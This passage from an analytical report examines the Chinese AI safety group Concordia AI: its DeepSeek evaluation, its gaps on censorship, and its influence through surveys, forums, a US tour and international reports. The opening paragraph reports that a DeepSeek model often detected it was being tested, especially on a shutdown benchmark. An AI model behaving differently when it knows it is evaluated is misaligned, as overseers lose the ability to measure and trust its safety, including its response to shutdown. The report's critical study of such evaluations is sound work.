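The first result matters most for DeepSeek, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without guardrails, but it is also the least certain. Concordia AI found that the model often showed signs of detecting that it was being tested, particularly on the shutdown benchmark, and advised caution with those figures. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the firm Neo Research had already reported in June that an earlier DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when it was being evaluated. Concordia AI still listed the shutdown figures among its key findings, although an evaluator keen to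 please its client could have cited the uncertainty as a reason to leave them out.

A fixed fee removes one incentive, but the evaluator may still want to be hired again. Concordia AI compared DeepSeek's model with those of Zhipu and Moonshot, which could become clients, and it had previously tested DeepSeek's models on its public monitoring platform. Its staff had no access to the model's internals. Having a second group repeat some of the tests would increase confidence in the results more than further promises about the contract would.

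### Criticism of the state

Concordia AI's willingness to criticise companies is little evidence of whether it would criticise the government. Its staff in Beijing need officials to talk to them, and people in the Chinese AI industry are careful about what they say. Liu, the DeepSeek researcher, broke off a sentence in his blog post about AI and communism, explaining that it might not get past the censors, even though he was describing communism as the better of two futures. Concordia AI publishes its newsletter in English on an American platform, where Chinese censors cannot delete it, but that does not protect its writers.

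The clearest gap in Concordia AI's work is political censorship. The 2024 survey defines safety narrowly, which is technically defensible but leaves much of what the Chinese state does in the name of *anquan* outside the main subject. The DeepSeek evaluation covers harmful manipulation, but its summary mentions no test of whether the model repeats official positions on Taiwan or Xinjiang, which China Media Project had checked with a few questions. This gap is weak evidence of fear or pressure, because the field rarely counts censorship as a frontier risk and a safety evaluator in London might well have skipped those questions too.

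Some evidence points the other way. The 2023 finding about unused government powers is a polite criticism of the state. Concordia AI is also not known to have withdrawn or softened a passage under official pressure, though successful pressure would rarely leave public evidence.

Concordia AI's public replies are mostly about money. It has denied having government funding, and the DeepSeek report has a passage on independence from the client. It also mentions that the European Union's AI Office chose it as one of 20 organisations for a 2026 workshop on what to require of independent evaluators, which is a sign of standing but not a certification. None of this shows what its writers leave out. To find that out, readers have to compare its account of a Chinese document with one by somebody who does not work in Beijing. Chen Yixin's essay, which lists political security first, would be a good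 place to start.

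## Who has used the publications, and for what

The weakest evidence that a publication has been used is that it is available to anyone who wants it. Stronger evidence is that people have read it, and stronger still is that they have cited it or brought it to a meeting. The strongest is that it has changed someone's view or a decision.

The record includes some citations and many meetings for foreign readers, and meetings and joint projects but almost no citations for Chinese readers. There is no known case, in China or abroad, of a person or institution changing a decision because of a Concordia AI publication.

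### Readers abroad

Likes on the newsletter's posts are a rough public sign of readership. Twelve posts that Concordia AI published between May and October 2026 got between 3 and 35 likes each, and the one announcing the 2026 survey got 18. The most-liked post was about whether it was safe for China to open-source its best models, which American companies had begun to build into their products. Likes surely understate the audience, since most people who read a newsletter by email never click on anything. A specialist newsletter can also be influential with few readers if some of them advise governments or work at AI labs.

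When Concordia AI prepared its first survey, it had in mind the decision whether to invite China to the first global AI safety summit, which British experts and officials were debating in the summer of 2023. Concordia AI's staff said on the Carnegie Council podcast that they had thought an English account of Chinese work especially important at that moment. China did attend, but the survey probably had little to do with the invitation, because it came out in October, after the summer's debate and shortly before the summit. British officials may have heard the findings earlier from Concordia AI's staff, but then any influence would have come from those conversations rather than the survey.

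Concordia AI's count of Chinese safety papers is easier to trace to a reader. Elias Mercer used the latest figures from the July 2026 survey in his EconoTimes article. He made his own point with them, pairing the rising output with doubts about funding in his headline. The figures can't be traced beyond his article.

Some foreign writers cite Concordia AI's work as an example of Chinese action on AI safety, rather than as a description of it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* cites the risk management framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory as a sign that an important state-backed lab is following global best practice. The article also reports, from other sources, that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments, a set of voluntary safety pledges from 2024, had fulfilled them, and that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of commitments.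 Citing the framework this way is fair, but a reader who has read in Concordia AI's survey that China takes frontier risks seriously, and who then takes the framework as confirmation, is relying on the same organisation twice.

Concordia AI's staff also spread its findings themselves, to people who may never have read its reports. Tse cited a figure from the 2025 survey in Time, where far more people were likely to see it. In her 2024 talk, Ng repeated the first survey's point about unused government powers to an international audience, and added that regulators had so far concentrated on social stability and data security. In a report on WAIC 2026, Sixth Tone, an English-language outlet in Shanghai, quoted Tse on the growing Chinese discussion of cybersecurity and critical infrastructure.

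### The 2026 visit to the United States

In October 2026, a Concordia AI delegation briefed technical staff and other employees at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on China's approach to AI safety. On the same tour, it met technology companies in New York and Washington, appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley and took part in events around the United Nations General Assembly. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reports these details, summarizing a Politico report from the same day.

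Tse and Ng said the discussions covered Chinese research, safety concerns and whether countries could coordinate to slow the development of more powerful systems. The surveys can help show how seriously people in Chinese AI take the risks, which was one of the American researchers' questions. But no survey of published documents could settle whether China would slow down if the US did, because that situation has not arisen. The closest thing to a public answer was the foreign ministry's "fearmongering" remark a few weeks earlier. The researchers may have hoped that people from Beijing could give them a less official answer.

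Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions that Concordia AI hosted, but Maxwell gives no dates or subjects for them. Contact between the two goes back to at least June 2023, when a DeepMind speaker appeared at Concordia AI's Beijing forum. Anthropic did not respond to Politico's request for comment, so it is unclear whether it met the delegation.

The tour is good evidence that people at a leading American lab were willing to listen to Concordia AI, but much weaker evidence that they used its publications. Maxwell mentions no report that the visitors presented or that their hosts had read, and quotes no OpenAI employee on what they learned. Years of publishing in English probably made Concordia AI easier to find and to trust. But Tse had also advised OpenAI around 2019, four years before the first survey, and he might have gained access without the publications.

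### A thinner trail in China

No Chinese standard, state think-tank report or company policy is known to cite a Concordia AI publication. The clearest trace in the Chinese press is Sina Tech's *多份AI安全治理成果在上海集中发布* (2026) ("Several AI safety governance results released in Shanghai"), which doesn't name the organisation. The article, dated 19 July 2026, reported on a forum at WAIC with more than 20 leading experts and policymakers. The forum's name and date match those of Concordia AI's own forum. The organisers released five results there, ranging from technical tools and grading standards to emergency plans and a "panoramic" assessment of the field. That assessment is probably the 2026 survey, because the Chinese title listed for the 2024 edition uses the same word, 全景 ("panoramic").

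TMTPost (2026), a Chinese technology news site, carried the same text and credited it to the state broadcaster CCTV News, so the two articles amount to one piece of coverage. That is still notable for a small organisation, although Chinese readers would have learned that the survey existed but not who wrote it. People's Daily Online's *AIセキュリティガバナンスの成果が上海で発表* (2026) reported the news in Japanese. Its translator rendered *anquan* as セキュリティ ("security"), whereas Concordia AI's English name for the forum uses "safety", so Japanese readers would probably have thought the forum was about cybersecurity.

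There are several possible reasons for the lack of citations, and most of them don't require Chinese readers to be uninterested:

- The surveys are in English and tell Chinese specialists about a field they already work in.
- Chinese specialists can also get foreign material without Concordia AI's help. On the Carnegie Council podcast, Concordia AI's own staff said that Chinese experts followed the European Union's AI law and OpenAI's alignment research "on a daily basis".
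- Concordia AI's staff sit on standards committees, where they can argue for a sentence in a draft. If the committee accepts it, the finished standard will not credit them.
- Officials may use the work in internal papers that outsiders never see.

The third reason seems to me the most important explanation of how Concordia AI could matter in China, but it is also the hardest to check.

The best evidence of Chinese demand is that a company, DeepSeek, paid for a risk evaluation. However, it paid for testing, and it is not known to have changed a model because of the results.

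### The forums in Shanghai

Concordia AI's forums at WAIC have brought together Chinese officials, state researchers and foreign specialists. At the July 2024 forum, described in Concordia AI (2024), a deputy secretary-general of the Shanghai government gave the opening remarks. Speakers came from CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and several Chinese universities. The foreign guests included Yoshua Bengio, Singapore's chief AI officer and the president of the Carnegie Endowment.

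Among the Chinese speakers, Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University wanted 10% of AI research and development to go to safety and security, and Ji Weidong of Shanghai Jiao Tong University supported one third. Zhang Linghan, a law professor, criticised the risk-based approach to regulation and said China was pursuing one based on values. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, asked for a "shared vocabulary" so that everyone would use terms such as "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) in the same way. Concordia AI's bilingual work could help with that, but there is no record of anyone adopting its terms.

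The host wrote this account, and it gives more space to what the panellists agreed on than to what they disputed. It also shows how small the field is, since Matt Sheehan spoke on a panel that Ng moderated and later wrote an analysis with Scott Singer that is one of the better outside checks on Concordia AI's description of China.

Concordia AI hosted another forum in 2025. By then, WAIC had become a hub for policy dialogues and workshops, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). The 2026 speakers included Bengio, former White House science adviser Alondra Nelson, UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Tsinghua governance scholar Xue Lan. They discussed open-weight models, global governance and AI systems that improve themselves.

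Bengio, Zhou and Xue had also all spoken in 2024. The best argument for holding the forum every year is probably that people who meet repeatedly may come to trust each other enough to discuss awkward subjects. A sceptic could answer that these three already believed AI was dangerous.

Publications play only a minor part in the 2024 account, which ends by referring readers to two slides in that year's survey for background on a Chinese industry association. By 2026, the forum was also a place to launch publications.

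### Writing with foreign scientists

Ng was one of 24 members of the writing group for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote to give governments a common account of the science. She is the only person on the whole writing team listed with an organisation based in China. Zhang Ya-Qin and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua were senior advisers, and China had a nominee on the panel that gave technical feedback.

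Ng's membership is good evidence that the organisers valued her knowledge, and it gave her a part in writing a text that reached many more governments than a newsletter could. The contributor list does not show which passages she drafted or whether she changed anybody's mind about China. Her work on the text was a personal contribution and should not count as a citation of Concordia AI's surveys.

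Tse has a similar position on the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus, an international report on AI safety research. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists 14 committee members. Six of the 13 besides Tse had spoken at Concordia AI's 2024 forum. The forum may have helped to build the group, or both sets of organisers may have invited the same well-known people.

Concordia AI reported in its newsletter that it took part in the Paris AI summit in early 2025. It also joined an international membership body, according to Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025*. Membership makes later conversations easier, but it doesn't by itself show that anyone read a report.

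### The official US–China talks

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reported that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to open new talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg 2026) described a dialogue held shortly before Xi's September visit to Washington as the two countries' first on AI. It was the first of the new series, but the two governments had already had an AI dialogue by July 2024. That month, at Concordia AI's forum, Xue and the Carnegie president said the two sides might have expected different things from that earlier dialogue.

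Lee, citing the White House's announcement, reports that the governments agreed at the September summit to create a channel for communicating about incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose next meeting is due by November. Neither government agreed to slow anything down. Trump had written beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said that it must stay under human control.

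Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) warns that leaders' support for the talks will produce only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up on decisions. Concordia AI works on evaluations and thresholds, so its publications could help these agencies, but there is no public sign that either government has used them for this.

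No known account credits Concordia AI's reports, forums or private meetings with bringing about the talks. Its newsletter covered them from the outside. In May, Concordia AI headed its analysis "What we know, what we don't know", a heading that a participant in the talks would not normally use. The OpenAI briefing took place in October, so it cannot have contributed to the September agreement.

The 2026 survey came out in July, between the two summits, after the governments had already decided in May to talk for their own reasons. Former officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. An American could want the talks for that purpose without believing that China was sincere about safety.

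Concordia AI's meetings could plausibly have helped. At the 2024 forum, Sheehan argued that experts in the two countries should start by comparing good practice, which could help prepare for an agreement between leaders. Xue and the Carnegie president also saw value in experts talking outside official channels. If they were right, many unofficial dialogues would deserve some of the credit for any later agreement, and it would be very hard to say how much Concordia AI deserved.

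The influence of the publications is also hard to show, because officials preparing for the September summit had other English sources on Chinese AI safety. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), for example, contains observations from Shanghai written with the summit in mind. Showing that Concordia AI's survey made a difference would require a briefing paper that cites it or an official who remembers using it.
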